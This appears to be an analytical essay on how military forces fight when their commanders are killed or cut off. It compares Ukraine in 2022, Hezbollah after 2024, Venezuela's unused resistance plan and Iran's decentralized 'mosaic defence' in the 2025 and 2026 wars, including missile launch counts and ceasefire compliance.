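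Units that dissolve seldom keep a record of it, and their former members have little reason to describe how they left. An account of the Al-Nida Division's dissolution exists only because the Americans won the war and could ask its commander where his 13,000 soldiers had gone.

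## Ukraine, Hezbollah and Venezuela, 2022 to 2026

In most of the cases from 1940 to 2003, a higher command survived but the soldiers had lost touch with it. The recent cases vary more. In 2022 Ukraine kept its leaders but could not coordinate many of its units in the first days of the invasion. Hezbollah lost its leader and most of its top commanders in 2024. Venezuela lost its president in January 2026 but kept almost everyone else in authority.

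### Ukraine's first days

When Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, its plan included eliminating Ukraine's political and military leaders, but the government and the General Staff survived. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues, 2022), a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), describes how the attempt failed. Ukraine's security service found and destroyed the groups that Russia had infiltrated into Kyiv. Russian commanders sent many Ukrainian generals personal messages urging them to surrender, and almost every colonel received a similar message from an anonymous number.

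Many units were still on their own for a while. The General Staff had expected the main attack in the eastern Donbas region and kept about half of its combat brigades there. It ordered troops towards the northern front only about seven hours before the invasion, so many had not reached their positions when it began. North of Kyiv, the Russians outnumbered the Ukrainians 12 to 1. Russian columns had orders to drive past any resistance, which left many Ukrainian units stranded behind them.

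Those units attacked whatever was in front of them. According to Zabrodskyi and his co-authors, the immediate task was clear even without instructions from above. Near Chernihiv, north-east of the capital, the 1st Tank Brigade was surrounded and short of infantry. It took in reservists and local defence troops, set up an all-round defence, and fought Russian units in forests at ranges of 100 to 200 metres, where the Russians could not use their numerical advantage. Elsewhere, Russian units drove into towns and asked residents where they were. Ukrainian artillery received word of their position and fired on them.

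This was a fairly easy test of delegated initiative, because Ukrainian troops did not need a statement of intent to know that they had to stop Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv. The professional brigades had also been preparing for such an attack since 2014, and in their war games they had assumed they would face the full strength of the Russian army.

Most Russian units received their orders only 24 hours before the invasion, and many lacked fuel, food and up-to-date maps. Battalions were told little more than to be at a certain place by a certain time. Zabrodskyi and colleagues think Russian junior commanders showed little initiative because nobody had told them what their superiors intended or how their own task fitted into the plan, not because they were incapable of it. Ukrainian units without orders therefore did better than Russian units that had orders and living commanders, though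 the Ukrainians were also defending their own country and had expected a war.

Volunteers were less useful at first. Ukraine had united its Territorial Defence Forces into a single organization only in January 2022, and the month before the invasion was too short to build their chains of command and hand out radios. They had plenty of willing people, many with military experience, but no heavy weapons and few links to the army's command, and they often got in the army's way. They became more valuable over the following months, first guarding rear areas, then holding ground, and eventually providing brigades for offensives.

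Local initiative also did little for air defence, which depends on many crews sharing the same information about what is in the air. In the first 48 hours Russia struck about 75 per cent of Ukraine's fixed air-defence sites but only about 10 per cent of the mobile ones. Many surviving crews spent the first day firing without coordination at whatever came near them. Ukraine shot down 12 to 18 per cent of Russian cruise missiles in the first phase of the war and 40 to 60 per cent in the next, once its defences recovered.

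Friendly fire was another danger. Ukrainian fighters and air-defence batteries at first took turns at set times, but it was difficult to tell infantry with shoulder-fired missiles whose turn it was. The air force then gave fighters and batteries separate areas. This works better for troops who may lose contact, because the boundaries still apply when no message arrives.

The surviving headquarters made decisions that no isolated unit could have made. It had begun to disperse ammunition a week before the invasion and moved aircraft and air-defence systems in the last hours. Once the direction of the attack was clear, it sent special forces north and formed new battalions from reservists, cadets and the teaching staff of the military academies. Massed fire from two artillery brigades then blunted the assault on Kyiv. Improvised fighting on the roads gave the General Staff time to organise this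 response. Bondar (2025), in *How Ukraine's War is Reshaping C4ISR for the Modern Battlefield*, also credits the leadership with deliberately giving small units and junior officers wide authority, because no headquarters could direct hundreds of missions along a front of more than 1,000 kilometres.

The RUSI study describes itself as testimony rather than scholarship. Two of its four authors took part in Ukraine's wartime decisions, and it draws on General Staff data that the authors could not publish. The study may therefore be generous to Ukrainian commanders, although it records that the defence plan called for troops on the approach from Crimea but no major units were there.

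### Dead generals and a Russian recovery

Ukrainian forces killed several Russian generals in 2022, among them Andrei Sukhovetsky, the deputy commander of an army, and struck Russian command posts. The effect on Russian operations is hard to separate from everything else that was going wrong. Russian commanders could see by 27 February, before Sukhovetsky died, that their advance had stalled. Over the next month, while Russia was losing senior officers, its forces gradually became more cohesive. They then turned to Donbas and gained ground against a Ukrainian army that was running out of shells. Zabrodskyi and colleagues write that Ukraine took the initiative that summer because its long-range strikes threatened Russian supplies.

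The deaths probably caused delay and confusion in particular formations, but each dead general had superiors who could appoint a replacement, as General Walker did in Korea. However, Russian units tended to repeat a failing attack until someone at a higher level changed the order, which makes such losses more dangerous. If that person is dead, the attacks may continue until a successor arrives and finds out about them.

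### Drone video and closer supervision

As the front settled, cheap drones began to give headquarters a live view of it. Jack Watling, who co-wrote the RUSI study, visited Ukrainian units over three years and describes the effect on command in *Dynamic Support Relationships in Modern Combined Arms Operations*. A battalion command post might keep six drones in the air, four of them watching the enemy and the battalion's own troops along the front line. A general can now see a company's mistakes as clearly as the umpires at a training ground can.

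Generals find this hard to ignore. Most have more experience of small battles than of running a campaign, and they want to step in when they see soldiers heading into danger. Watling reports that General Oleksandr Syrskyi, the head of the armed forces, quite often contacted battalion and company commanders directly in important sectors and told them what to do.

Such calls led subordinate units to wait for instructions, which slowed them. The staffs in between lost track of what the top commander wanted and became passive. They then struggled to regain control when his attention moved elsewhere. The top headquarters also had less time for its own decisions. An army in this condition would probably cope worse with the loss of its senior commanders than the Ukrainian army of February 2022.

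Roger McDermott gives a similar warning in the Modern War Institute's *Drones Have Changed the Battlefield. They Have Not Solved the Command Problem*. He calls the practice "technologically enabled micromanagement" and points out that a symbol on a screen cannot show whether a company's leader has slept in the past two days. Neither he nor Watling offers figures on how often senior officers intervene. But the tools for intervening are improving. NextGen Defense describes a Ukrainian system called Mission Control that replaces paper reports and lets commanders see all drone crews in real time.

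Other observers think drones help decentralize command. Small Wars Journal's *Decentralize or Defeat* (2026) contrasts America's centralized intelligence system with a Ukrainian network of cheap drones that lets small units find targets and make decisions themselves. Watling's own observations partly support this. In one Ukrainian company command post, six people had about as much information as the staff of a much larger Western one, with very little radio traffic. They could watch neighbouring units' drone video and coordinate with those units without going through a higher headquarters.

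These accounts are compatible, because the same video that helps a captain work with an adjacent company also lets a general overrule the captain. Which use prevails seems to depend more on senior officers' habits than on the equipment. Watling wants these officers to leave imperfect but useful local decisions alone and use the weapons they control directly to make up for the errors. He accepts that they should sometimes step in, for example to warn an advancing company that it is about to leave the area where friendly jamming protects it.

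Direct links between neighbouring units do not guarantee coordination either. Near Pokrovsk in January 2025, a battalion's drone teams planned a two-hour operation that took eight hours. Their own battalion had arranged its jamming so that they could launch, but the neighbouring units had not, and it was hard to find out whose jammer was still on. Watling thinks companies should settle such matters with each other, because referring them all upward overloads headquarters, much as in Hubbard et al.'s overload model.

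### Hezbollah after September 2024

Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shi'ite movement that Iran's Revolutionary Guard founded in 1982, lost its commanders in stages. According to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), Israeli air strikes killed more than three dozen senior commanders in the ten months after October 2023, mostly from the southern front and the Radwan special forces. Another strike killed Fuad Shukr, Hezbollah's most senior military official, in July 2024. USIP's *Hezbollah's Losses* also describes the attacks of 17 and 18 September, in which members' pagers and walkie-talkies exploded, killing more than 30 people and injuring over 3,000. On 27 September Israel bombed the bunker of the group's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, killing him and other leaders, and his most likely successor died soon afterwards.

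Four days after Nasrallah's death, Israel announced that its ground forces had entered southern Lebanon. Accounts of the state of Hezbollah's command at that point conflict. In an October 2024 Reuters report by Bassam, Perry and Cornwell, a Hezbollah field commander and a source close to the group said that a new operations room was working within 72 hours and sending orders to the south. Another source said that the group's own fixed-line telephone network was essential to this. But a member quoted by the French newspaper Le Figaro a year later said that nobody had answered calls for ten days. Iran International's *Iran helped Hezbollah rebuild command structure in Lebanon*, which relays that investigation, adds that Iranian officers arrived after about two weeks and needed ten more days to rebuild the military structure.

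A field commander speaking to Reuters during a war had good reason to make the recovery sound quick. Both accounts could also be partly true, since a small operations room can exist while most of the organization does not know how to reach it.

Fighters in the southern villages had tunnels, hidden positions and weapons, and they had prepared for years to fight on that ground. The field commander said they could carry out orders as conditions at the front allowed. At the village of Odaisseh, just after an Israeli bombardment, hidden fighters attacked advancing troops with mines and anti-tank missiles. This was apparently the fight on 2 October in which Israel reported five commandos killed and five severely wounded.

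Such ambushes did not amount to a defence of the south. Lawfare, an American journal on law and security, describes Hezbollah's resistance as mostly sporadic ambushes and suggests that the group either had no strategy for the war or had lost the communications needed to carry one out. By late November Israel had taken key ground from which Hezbollah had fired rockets. In August 2025 Naim Qassem, Nasrallah's successor, admitted that nearly 5,000 fighters had died and 13,000 had been wounded, together about 45 per cent of the group's estimated strength.

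The rocket fire is harder to interpret, because destroyed launchers, missing orders and a decision to hold back would each reduce it. Israeli officials had expected thousands of missiles and rockets a day, but in early October Hezbollah was firing 100 to 200, which they took as a sign of weakness. Hezbollah sources told Reuters that the group was saving its best missiles for a long war and did not want to give Israel a pretext to bomb Beirut's airport.

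The ceasefire of 27 November 2024 did halt the fighting, so by then someone in Hezbollah could apparently get the units to stop. The ability to recall them had either recovered or never entirely failed.

Israeli intelligence had penetrated Hezbollah's command, and the group was rebuilt with this in mind. Bassam, Perry and colleagues reported for Reuters in March 2026 that about 100 officers of the Revolutionary Guard arrived shortly after the ceasefire, retrained fighters and replaced the hierarchy with small units that knew little about each other's operations. One researcher compared the new structure to Hezbollah's cells of the 1980s and to the mosaic defence that the Guard uses in Iran.

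Hezbollah went back to war on 2 March 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. It fired hundreds of missiles in under three weeks. On 11 March it launched some of them at the same moment as Iran, following a plan drawn up by Iranian officers, which required central timing. Ynet's opinion article *Not crumbling, not collapsing* judged, nearly two weeks into the fighting, that Qassem was making the main decisions through a fairly intact chain of command. The reorganized Hezbollah was therefore a set of small units under a working central command, rather than a force that had learned to do without one.

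Hezbollah was also smaller and more cautious than before 2024. *From shock to adaptation* (2026), by the Dutch institute Clingendael, called it weakened but more resilient and harder to see into. By August, an Israeli research centre thought the group was moving towards guerrilla war, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Hezbollah shifts to low-intensity guerrilla warfare, Alma assessment finds*. *Lebanon disarmament plan stalls as Hezbollah shifts to guerrilla tactics* (Ben Kimon, 2026) describes preparations for small cells to use drones, ambushes and roadside bombs. In November, a Lebanese newspaper reported that the group had stopped using networks that Israel could intercept and was rationing some anti-tank missiles, according to Naharnet's *Hezbollah shifts to guerrilla tactics, drone warfare ahead of potential Israeli incursion* (2026).

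Nearly all of this comes from Israeli analysts and officials or from anonymous Hezbollah members, so the details are uncertain, but the accounts are broadly consistent. Hezbollah gave up some of its ability to fight as one force to become harder to destroy. A captured or compromised cell cannot reveal plans it never knew, but cells that don't know about each other also cannot come to each other's aid.

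### Venezuela's unused plan

Nicolás Maduro's government had announced how Venezuela would fight on. In September 2025, as US warships gathered in the Caribbean, Maduro activated 284 "battle fronts" under a scheme called Plan Independencia 200, according to the Miami Herald's *Venezuela activates 284 'battle fronts' amid rising tensions with Washington*. The government spoke of "prolonged resistance", in which small units at more than 280 sites would wage a guerrilla war against an invader.

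On 3 January 2026 more than 200 US special operations troops landed in Caracas and captured Maduro and his wife without losing any of their own. ACLED's *Q&A* (2026), from an organization that records political violence, reports that US forces used more than 150 aircraft and hit at least seven military sites, and notes "the complete lack of military response". Only Maduro's security detail tried to repel the raid, and it suffered most of the deaths. Venezuela later put its losses at 47 soldiers, and 32 Cuban military personnel also died.

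No guerrilla campaign followed. The next morning, soldiers were guarding main roads and government buildings. Pro-government militias set up checkpoints in Caracas, and Colombian armed groups that had promised to defend Venezuela's revolution issued statements. ACLED recorded only a few protests for Maduro's release, mostly by government employees and party members.

Poor training and neglect explain much of what happened that night. *Imagery from Venezuela Shows a Surgical Strike, Not Shock and Awe*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, found air-defence units parked in the open without camouflage, although the government had been expecting trouble for months. It concludes that jamming, and possibly cyber attacks, badly degraded Venezuelan command, and that years of corruption, cronyism and low morale had already weakened the forces. According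 to Latin Times, The New York Times found that Russian-made air-defence systems were not connected to radar and that some parts were still in storage. Some observers suspected that members of Maduro's inner circle had betrayed him, which would also explain the silence, but the evidence is circumstantial.

These weaknesses explain the lack of resistance in the following weeks less well. Fighters can plant roadside bombs without radar, and even a demoralized army usually contains a few people who want to fight. But the plan assumed that the invaders would stay, and the Americans had flown out within hours, leaving hardly anyone to fight.

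Venezuela also still had a government, and it told nobody to resist. The raid had left the regular forces and their headquarters alone. CSIS suggests Washington may have spared them deliberately because it wanted to work through the existing authorities and needed the army to keep order. Vice President Delcy Rodríguez became interim president on 5 January with the backing of the defence minister, Vladimir Padrino. President Trump had already spoken to her, and CSIS's *The Maduro Raid* quotes his claim that she was "essentially willing" to do what Washington wanted. By March her government had restored diplomatic relations with the United States and was cooperating closely, according to *Aftermath of US intervention*, a report by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA). *The Maduro Raid* had predicted that a government of Maduro loyalists would never follow American directions.

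Rodríguez had a strong reason to negotiate, since Trump had a second wave of strikes ready and threatened her with a worse fate than Maduro's. She also kept control of the army. On 19 March she dismissed Padrino, and the next day replaced several senior commanders. An officer who wanted to start a guerrilla war in January would have been disobeying a chain of command that was still intact.

Venezuela rehearsed part of the plan in repeated exercises in the autumn of 2025. The Saudi newspaper Okaz reported that most took place at night, that police and civilians joined in, and that the troops did not stay in position afterwards. In November the armed forces and the militia carried out a two-day nationwide deployment, described in Latin Times' *Venezuela confirms 48-hour nationwide military deployment citing imperial threats*. In these drills, people practised getting to their posts. Accounts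 of the drills do not mention units practising what to do if the president disappeared and no orders came, though prolonged resistance would have required it.

The best explanation for why the resistance never began is that the surviving government chose not to start it, and the absence of an occupier made that choice easier. Low morale and poor equipment might have ruined the plan if it had gone ahead. The case is weak evidence about whether scattered units can fight without leaders, because the leaders who remained did not want them to fight. It does show that a plan for resistance needs a clear rule about when it starts and who may call it off. If the surviving government decides both, an enemy can try to prevent the resistance by leaving in place a government that will negotiate.

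## Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel killed much of Iran's military leadership in June 2025. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and their opening strikes killed supreme leader Ali Khamenei, the head of the Revolutionary Guard and many other senior commanders. Iran fired hundreds of missiles the same day and was still firing more than five weeks later, when the two sides agreed on a ceasefire. Iranian forces had therefore faced two attempts to kill their leaders in less than nine months, with time in between to learn from the first.

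Iran is the closest recent case to a force fighting on without its top command, but it soon had a new Guard commander and, in March, a new supreme leader. Much of the evidence comes from the warring governments, which had reasons to distort it.

### Mosaic defence

Mosaic defence is Iran's doctrine of semi-autonomous provincial commands that can fight without direction from Tehran. The Soufan Center (2026), a New York research organization, says it was announced in 2005 under General Mohammad Jafari. According to Small Wars Journal's *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command* (2026), Jafari, who had fought in the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s, thought the Revolutionary Guard should be less centralized, concentrate more on the provinces and work more closely with the Basij, its volunteer militia. Iran had also studied the American campaigns in Afghanistan and Iraq and wanted a structure that would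 survive attacks on its command.

RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses* reports that the Guard reorganized itself around 2009 into 31 commands, one for each province, each with its own headquarters and chain of command. The units can move, supply themselves and make their own decisions within general directions that Tehran sets in advance. Local supplies matter because a unit with permission to act can do little if its ammunition is in a distant depot.

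The doctrine is mainly a plan to defeat a land invasion. Iran's regular army would meet the invaders first, and the Guard and the Basij would then ambush them in the cities and attack their supply lines. In both recent wars, however, the enemy attacked mainly from the air, and Iran answered with missiles and drones. Iran's ballistic missiles do not belong to the provincial commands. *Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps Aerospace Force Headquarters in Iran*, by the Alma Center, an Israeli research centre, describes a single missile command near Tehran, whose five main units store, maintain and fire the missiles from bases around the country.

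Just Security, an American law and policy journal, nevertheless writes that each of the 31 provincial commands had pre-delegated launch authority. That may be true of drones and short-range rockets, or people may now use "mosaic defence" loosely for any delegation to lower commanders. Either way, the air war tested advance instructions and succession of command, but not the provincial guerrilla war that Jafari had planned.

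The Indian defence institute CAPSS (2026) describes Iran as having several layers of successors chosen in advance for every senior post, so that an enemy could kill two or three tiers of leaders without automatically leaving a vacancy. An interim council can act in place of the supreme leader until the Assembly of Experts, a clerical body, selects a new one. CAPSS cautions that a political handover is harder for outsiders to verify than a missile launch.

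### The war of June 2025

Israel attacked on 13 June 2025 and tried to kill the key people in Iran's chain of command within 48 hours. Iran fired no missiles for the first 18 hours. By 24 June it had launched twelve waves of missiles and drones, including 370 to 550 ballistic missiles. Its attacks had by then become smaller and less coordinated.

Small Wars Journal attributes this partly to the deaths of generals and chiefs of staff at several levels, which left posts vacant and the command structure in chaos. It accepts that the destruction of launchers, radars and depots is also a plausible explanation. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, favoured that explanation from the start. Its *Iran Update Special Report, June 14, 2025, Morning Edition* (2025) found that Iran had used far fewer weapons than it planned because Israel had hit the launchers and silos.

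The same update reports that Khamenei had already replaced the dead commander of the Guard's Aerospace Force, which runs the missile and drone programmes. That post was vacant for about a day at most. Lower posts may have stayed vacant longer, but no published count shows how many there were or which launches the vacancies delayed. The 2025 war is therefore weaker evidence for the effects of decapitation than it first appears.

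Small Wars Journal points out that the 2025 attack surprised Iran, but before the 2026 war a large American build-up in the region gave it warning and time to plan for several contingencies.

### Launches after 28 February

Iran responded much faster in 2026, although Khamenei was dead. The table shows how many ballistic missiles it fired in the first five days of each war. The counts come from *Iran's Missile Firepower Has Almost Run Out* (Cicurel, 2026), written for JINSA, a Washington institute that promotes US–Israeli military cooperation.

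| Day of the war | 2025, at Israel | 2026, at Israel | 2026, at all targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None for 18 hours | 73 | 428 |
| 2 | 200 | 57 | 170 |
| 3 | 105 | 28 | 186 |
| 4 | 68 | 20 | 108 |
| 5 | 37 | 9 | 42 |

Total fire in 2026 fell by 90 per cent in five days. Cicurel and Park both describe this steep fall, but the exact numbers are uncertain. Cicurel's figures for the first four days add up to 892 missiles, while Park's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports an official total of only "more than" 500, along with over 2,000 drones.

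Cicurel expected the decline to continue and thought Iran might lose its ability to hit Israel within about a week, but it did not. Breaking Defense's *Six key takeaways about Iran’s missiles, two months into the war* (2026) reports that Iran fired about 650 medium-range missiles at Israel. If Cicurel's count of 187 for the first five days is right, Iran fired some 460 more in the five weeks before the ceasefire, or about 13 a day, slightly more than on the fifth day. In the first month, Iran also launched at least 1,372 missile attacks and 4,415 drone attacks on the Gulf states. Kuwait reported a new surge on the fifteenth day, and attacks on Saudi Arabia increased after the first week.

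Iranian forces therefore kept fighting, though at a much lower level than they had planned. In November 2025, Iranian officials had talked of firing thousands of missiles at Israel in any future war.

The comparison with 2025 supports mosaic defence less than most accounts suggest. Iran fired 187 missiles at Israel in the first five days of the 2026 fighting, against 410 in the first five days in 2025, and the rate of fire fell slightly faster. The United States was also bombing Iran throughout this period in 2026, and Iran spread its fire across the region, so the figures do not show that delegation made Iran's performance worse. But most of the additional attacks in 2026 were against the Gulf states, which Iran could reach with drones and short-range missiles. It had perhaps three or four times as many short-range missiles as missiles that could reach Israel.

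### What launch rates cannot reveal

Early in the war Sascha Bruchmann, an analyst at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, told RFE/RL that Iran's barrages implied a functioning command system. Others took the later fall in launches as a sign that command was breaking down. A simulation by Daniyel Bilar, posted on the open research archive Zenodo, casts doubt on both inferences.

In Bilar's model, software agents represent the Guard's missile launch crews, and attacks gradually destroy their launchers. The model compares three accounts of who is in charge:

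- Surviving commanders actively direct the crews through a distributed network.
- The crews carry out a programme fixed before the war, and nobody directs them.
- Command is partly degraded, so the crews operate in a mixture of these two ways.

Bilar ran the simulation 1,350 times and found no statistically significant difference in launch rates between the three. The rank-biserial correlation for launch rates was below 0.08, on a scale where 0 means neither set of runs tends to have higher values and 1 means every run in one set is higher than every run in the other. At 0.08, a random run from the set that tends to be higher would have a higher launch rate than a random run from the other set about 54 per cent of the time, slightly more than the 50 per cent expected by chance.

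The only reliable clue was what Bilar calls the emergent target ratio, which appears to measure the share of fire aimed at targets that arose after the war began. Its correlation was 0.67, equivalent to about 84 per cent in the same draw. The reasoning is that a crew without a commander can keep firing at a fixed air base for weeks, but somebody has to tell it about a ship that arrived yesterday. Bilar notes that the data needed to calculate the ratio for Iran are not public.

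The first versions of the simulation assumed that only about a quarter of the launchers survived by day seven, and that these losses hid any difference in command. American intelligence later estimated that 40 to 50 per cent had survived at the April ceasefire. Bilar acknowledged that this estimate invalidated the mechanism as originally described. He then ran the model another 1,800 times, with three patterns of launcher losses and three rules for rationing missiles. Launch rates again did not distinguish between the three accounts in 107 of 108 tests.

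The result depends on how the model's crews behave and does not show which account was true of Iran. But it means that even a very accurate count of launches is poor evidence of whether anyone was giving orders. Whether crews obey an order to stop is better evidence, because a crew that is out of contact and working through a prewar list would not obey it.

### Why the firing lasted

Iran could keep fighting in large part because it still had weapons. Cicurel estimated on 6 March that Iran had lost 75 per cent of its launchers. In mid-March an Israeli official said that 260 to 290 of Iran's 410 to 440 launchers were destroyed or out of action. If about half were usable in April, either the earlier estimates were too high or Iran had recovered some launchers. Both are likely. Israel had bombed the entrances to underground missile bases, and crews can sometimes dig out launchers trapped inside.

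Iran also had plenty of weapons left. Breaking Defense reports an Israeli estimate that about 1,000 of 2,500 medium-range missiles remained, and says the United States could confirm the destruction of only about a third of Iran's missiles. Drones do not need the scarce missile launchers.

But the weapons still needed troops to fire them. Israeli intelligence claimed in March 2026 that Iranian missile troops were refusing orders and deserting, as most of Iraq's Al-Nida Division had in 2003. If so, enough of them stayed to keep firing, and the available accounts do not explain why.

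Iran also replaced its leaders quickly. Ahmad Vahidi took command of the Guard at the beginning of the war and, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Militant Republic of Iran*, has overseen its missile and drone attacks. This suggests that the crews were not leaderless for long, although it does not show how many of them Vahidi could reach. Quick replacement cannot fully explain the difference between the wars, because Khamenei also filled the top missile post quickly in 2025.

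The best evidence for delegation is the speed of the first response. In 2025, with Khamenei alive, the missile force took 18 hours to fire. In 2026 it fired 428 missiles on the day he died. Crews could hardly have done that if they had needed to wait for new leaders. Advance warning must have helped too, since crews could prepare their launchers before the attack, and its effect is hard to separate from that of delegation. After the first days, surviving launchers and missile stocks probably mattered more than the command arrangements.

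Some communication also survived. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute told the Financial Times of reports that Iran had a military fibre-optic network. Such cables are much harder to jam than radio.

### Scattered fire and a closed strait

Missile attacks on Israel work better when many missiles arrive together, because radars and interceptors then have to handle more targets at once. Iran fired large salvos in 2024 and 2025, but stopped doing so after the first two days of the 2026 war. Ralph Savelsberg, a missile-defence specialist, wrote in Breaking Defense that attacks on the Guard's leaders may have prevented Iran from coordinating large raids, but that Iran may also have wanted to save missiles for a longer war. Israel's defences intercepted almost 90 per cent of the missiles.

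The Institute for the Study of War judged in *The War in Iran* (15 March 2026) that the Guard "almost certainly" lacked the command and control to run a central plan that used some kinds of missile and held others back. Iran had repeatedly described its units as firing at will, and to change strategy mid-war, headquarters would have had to get new instructions to all of them. Colin Clarke of the Soufan Center told RFE/RL that decentralized units would be harder to find and finish off but would not achieve critical mass.

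Some of Iran's attacks are still difficult to explain without central direction. Three weeks into the war it fired two missiles at Diego Garcia, an island with a British and American base 3,800 kilometres away. Iranian officials had said for years that they limited their missiles' range to 2,000 kilometres, and Savelsberg thinks these were probably modified satellite launchers. A local crew probably would not have made that decision alone. The joint launch with Hezbollah on 11 March is also hard to explain without central direction. The institute's judgment could still be right, because a headquarters can arrange a few special launches without being able to manage the whole country's missile stocks.

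The choice of targets in Saudi Arabia is harder to interpret. Nearly 70 per cent of the drones and missiles the Saudis reported intercepting in the first three weeks were heading for the oil-rich Eastern Province or particular oil facilities. Headquarters might have selected these targets day by day, but a general instruction to attack the oil industry would have produced the same pattern.

Iran needed much less coordination for its greatest success, which was largely shutting down shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf. The price of Brent crude rose from about $72 a barrel before the war to $118 at the end of March. Spencer Faragasso of the Institute for Science and International Security observed in the Washington Examiner's *How Iran has changed from the start of the war* (2026) that Iran had hit relatively few tankers, but that the fear of attack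 was enough to stop traffic. Brian Carter of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that a country could make the United States give up by driving up shipping and oil prices.

Attacking shipping, like an ambush or a raid, suits delegated initiative because only one or two units need to act. Suppose that ten surviving crews, acting independently, each have a one-in-ten chance of attacking a ship on a given day. There will be at least one attack on about two days out of three, and the effect on shipowners will be much the same whichever crew is responsible. The chance that all ten attack on the same day is practically zero, so crews acting this way would be useless for a mass salvo.

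The institute had recognized this danger in its March assessment. It called the military campaign a success so far but warned that even a single missile or drone attack could let Iran win. As a precedent, it cited the Houthi movement in Yemen, which fired a few drones at a Saudi oil facility in Jeddah in 2022, after which Saudi Arabia ended up accepting a ceasefire that favoured the Houthis. The later accounts of Iranian strategic success are therefore consistent with the assessment that central direction had broken down. Iran's fire had little combined military effect, but scattered attacks were enough to serve its political purpose. A force that needed to defend a city or retake territory could not have relied on them.

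### Oman and deniability

On 1 March two Iranian drones reached the port of Duqm in Oman, which had been mediating between Iran and the United States. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reports that one drone hit a building where foreign workers lived and injured one of them, and that debris from the other fell near fuel tanks.

Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, disowned the attack the same day, in the interview where he called military units "independent and somewhat isolated". Iran International's *Iran military units acting independently, Foreign Minister says* (2026) quotes him as saying that the government had already told the armed forces to be careful about their targets.

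If the units really were isolated, a crew with general instructions to hit American interests in the Gulf might easily have chosen a port that the US Navy uses, and might not have known or cared that its government needed Oman's goodwill. RFE/RL's experts also mention navigation errors, which could have caused a strike on Oman without anyone deciding to attack it.

The statement was also convenient, because it let Iran put pressure on a Gulf state while keeping its mediator, and nobody outside the chain of command could disprove it. It fits poorly with another of Araghchi's claims, since a government that cannot choose its targets would struggle to decide when the war ends. P2P Foundation's *Iran's Decentralized Mosaic Defense Strategy* quotes his boast that mosaic defence "enables us to decide when—and how—war will end".

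Ten days after Araghchi's assurance, a drone attack struck Omani oil facilities. Either the warning about targets had not reached the crews, somebody had decided to ignore it, or it had only ever been a diplomatic courtesy. Iranian officials did not always blame isolated units. After Turkey intercepted a missile near its border on 4 March and Azerbaijan accused Iran of a drone attack on an airport the next day, the head of Iran's armed forces denied both attacks.

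The Oman strikes could therefore have been either a real loss of control or a deliberate attack followed by an excuse. A government that delegates widely can blame its subordinates for an attack whether or not it ordered it. But the countries attacked may not accept that excuse, and Saudi Arabia threatened to strike back if the attacks on its territory continued.

### The April ceasefire

President Trump announced a two-week ceasefire on the evening of 7 April. TWZ's *Questions Loom Over Iran Ceasefire* (2026) reports that Iran said it would take time for word to reach its military units. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, suggested that Iran find a carrier pigeon for its troops in remote places. US communications were working, and at least one American B-52 bomber was recalled to its base in England with its weapons still under its wings.

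Mojtaba Khamenei had become supreme leader after his father's death. *US Israel Iran Ceasefire Latest Update* (Parul, 2026), in the Sunday Guardian, reports that nearly two hours after Trump's announcement, state television broadcast Khamenei's order for all military units to stop firing. Television can reach a crew that has lost its military network, much as the BBC's midday news reached Colonel Johnson in Normandy. But the crew must have a television on and believe what it hears, and Khamenei, who was reportedly wounded, had not appeared in public.

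JINSA's *Operations Epic Fury and Roaring Lion* (2026) counts 155 missiles and drones fired at Israel and the Gulf states on 8 April, after the ceasefire took effect, and 14 drones the following day. JINSA thinks both damaged command and deliberate pressure were probably responsible for these attacks.

There is evidence that some of the firing after the ceasefire was deliberate. WRTV's *Iran ceasefire doesn’t Halt Lebanon clashes; Israel pursues Hezbollah forces* records that the fire stopped for a time, then restarted around the time an Iranian oil refinery on Lavan Island was attacked. ACLED's *Middle East Overview* (2026) describes that morning's strikes on Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates as a response to the bombing of the refinery. Crews that had not received the ceasefire order would have had no reason to pause. If they did pause and then retaliated within hours,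 somebody was probably directing at least some of them.

By 9 April Iran's fire had almost ended. Bahrain intercepted seven more "Iranian" drones on 13 April, but the Institute for the Study of War thinks Iraqi militias, which Iran supplies with drones, were probably responsible for at least some of the attacks at that time. Iran did not fire missiles at Israel again for two months. The missile force had therefore kept or regained a way to stop its crews, even though many had been fighting with wide freedom. This is strong evidence that the crews were not still simply carrying out a fixed programme in April, although some may have been in early March.

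The 2025 war ended more neatly. Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, June 24, 2025, Morning Edition* (2025) counts at least seven Iranian missile attacks around the ceasefire deadline, five of them before it. Perhaps a more centralized force is easier to stop, but the 2025 war was also shorter and had fewer participants, and the elder Khamenei was alive to give the order to stop.

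### Whose orders the units obeyed

A recall can also fail because the person who announces a halt does not control the units. On 17 April Araghchi declared the Strait of Hormuz "completely open" to commercial shipping. The next day the Guard's navy attacked several ships and announced that no vessel could pass. The Institute for the Study of War sees this as a deliberate move by Vahidi and his circle to take control of the negotiations from the civilian politicians. If so, the crews who fired on the ships were obeying their commander.

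Set beside each other, the announcements of restraint in 2026 had very different results.

| Date | Announcement | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Araghchi says the forces have instructions to choose targets carefully | A drone attack hits Omani oil facilities on 11 March |
| Early March | The president announces an order to stop attacks on Gulf countries | Dozens more attacks |
| 8 April | The supreme leader orders all units to stop firing | 155 missiles and drones that day, 14 drones the next |
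| 17 April | Araghchi declares the strait open | The Guard's navy attacks ships the next day |
| 8 June | The military declares a halt to strikes on Israel | Both sides hold their fire within hours |

The June entry followed a short exchange of fire. Iran launched missiles at Israel on 7 June, after an Israeli strike on Beirut. Space War's *Iran launches missiles at Israel for first time since Mideast truce* reports that the Guard called the attack a warning. Iran's military declared a halt the next day, according to Hilotin, Borbon and colleagues (2026) in *Live updates*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel and Iran appear to pause strikes after trading fire* (2026) describes both countries backing away from further strikes.

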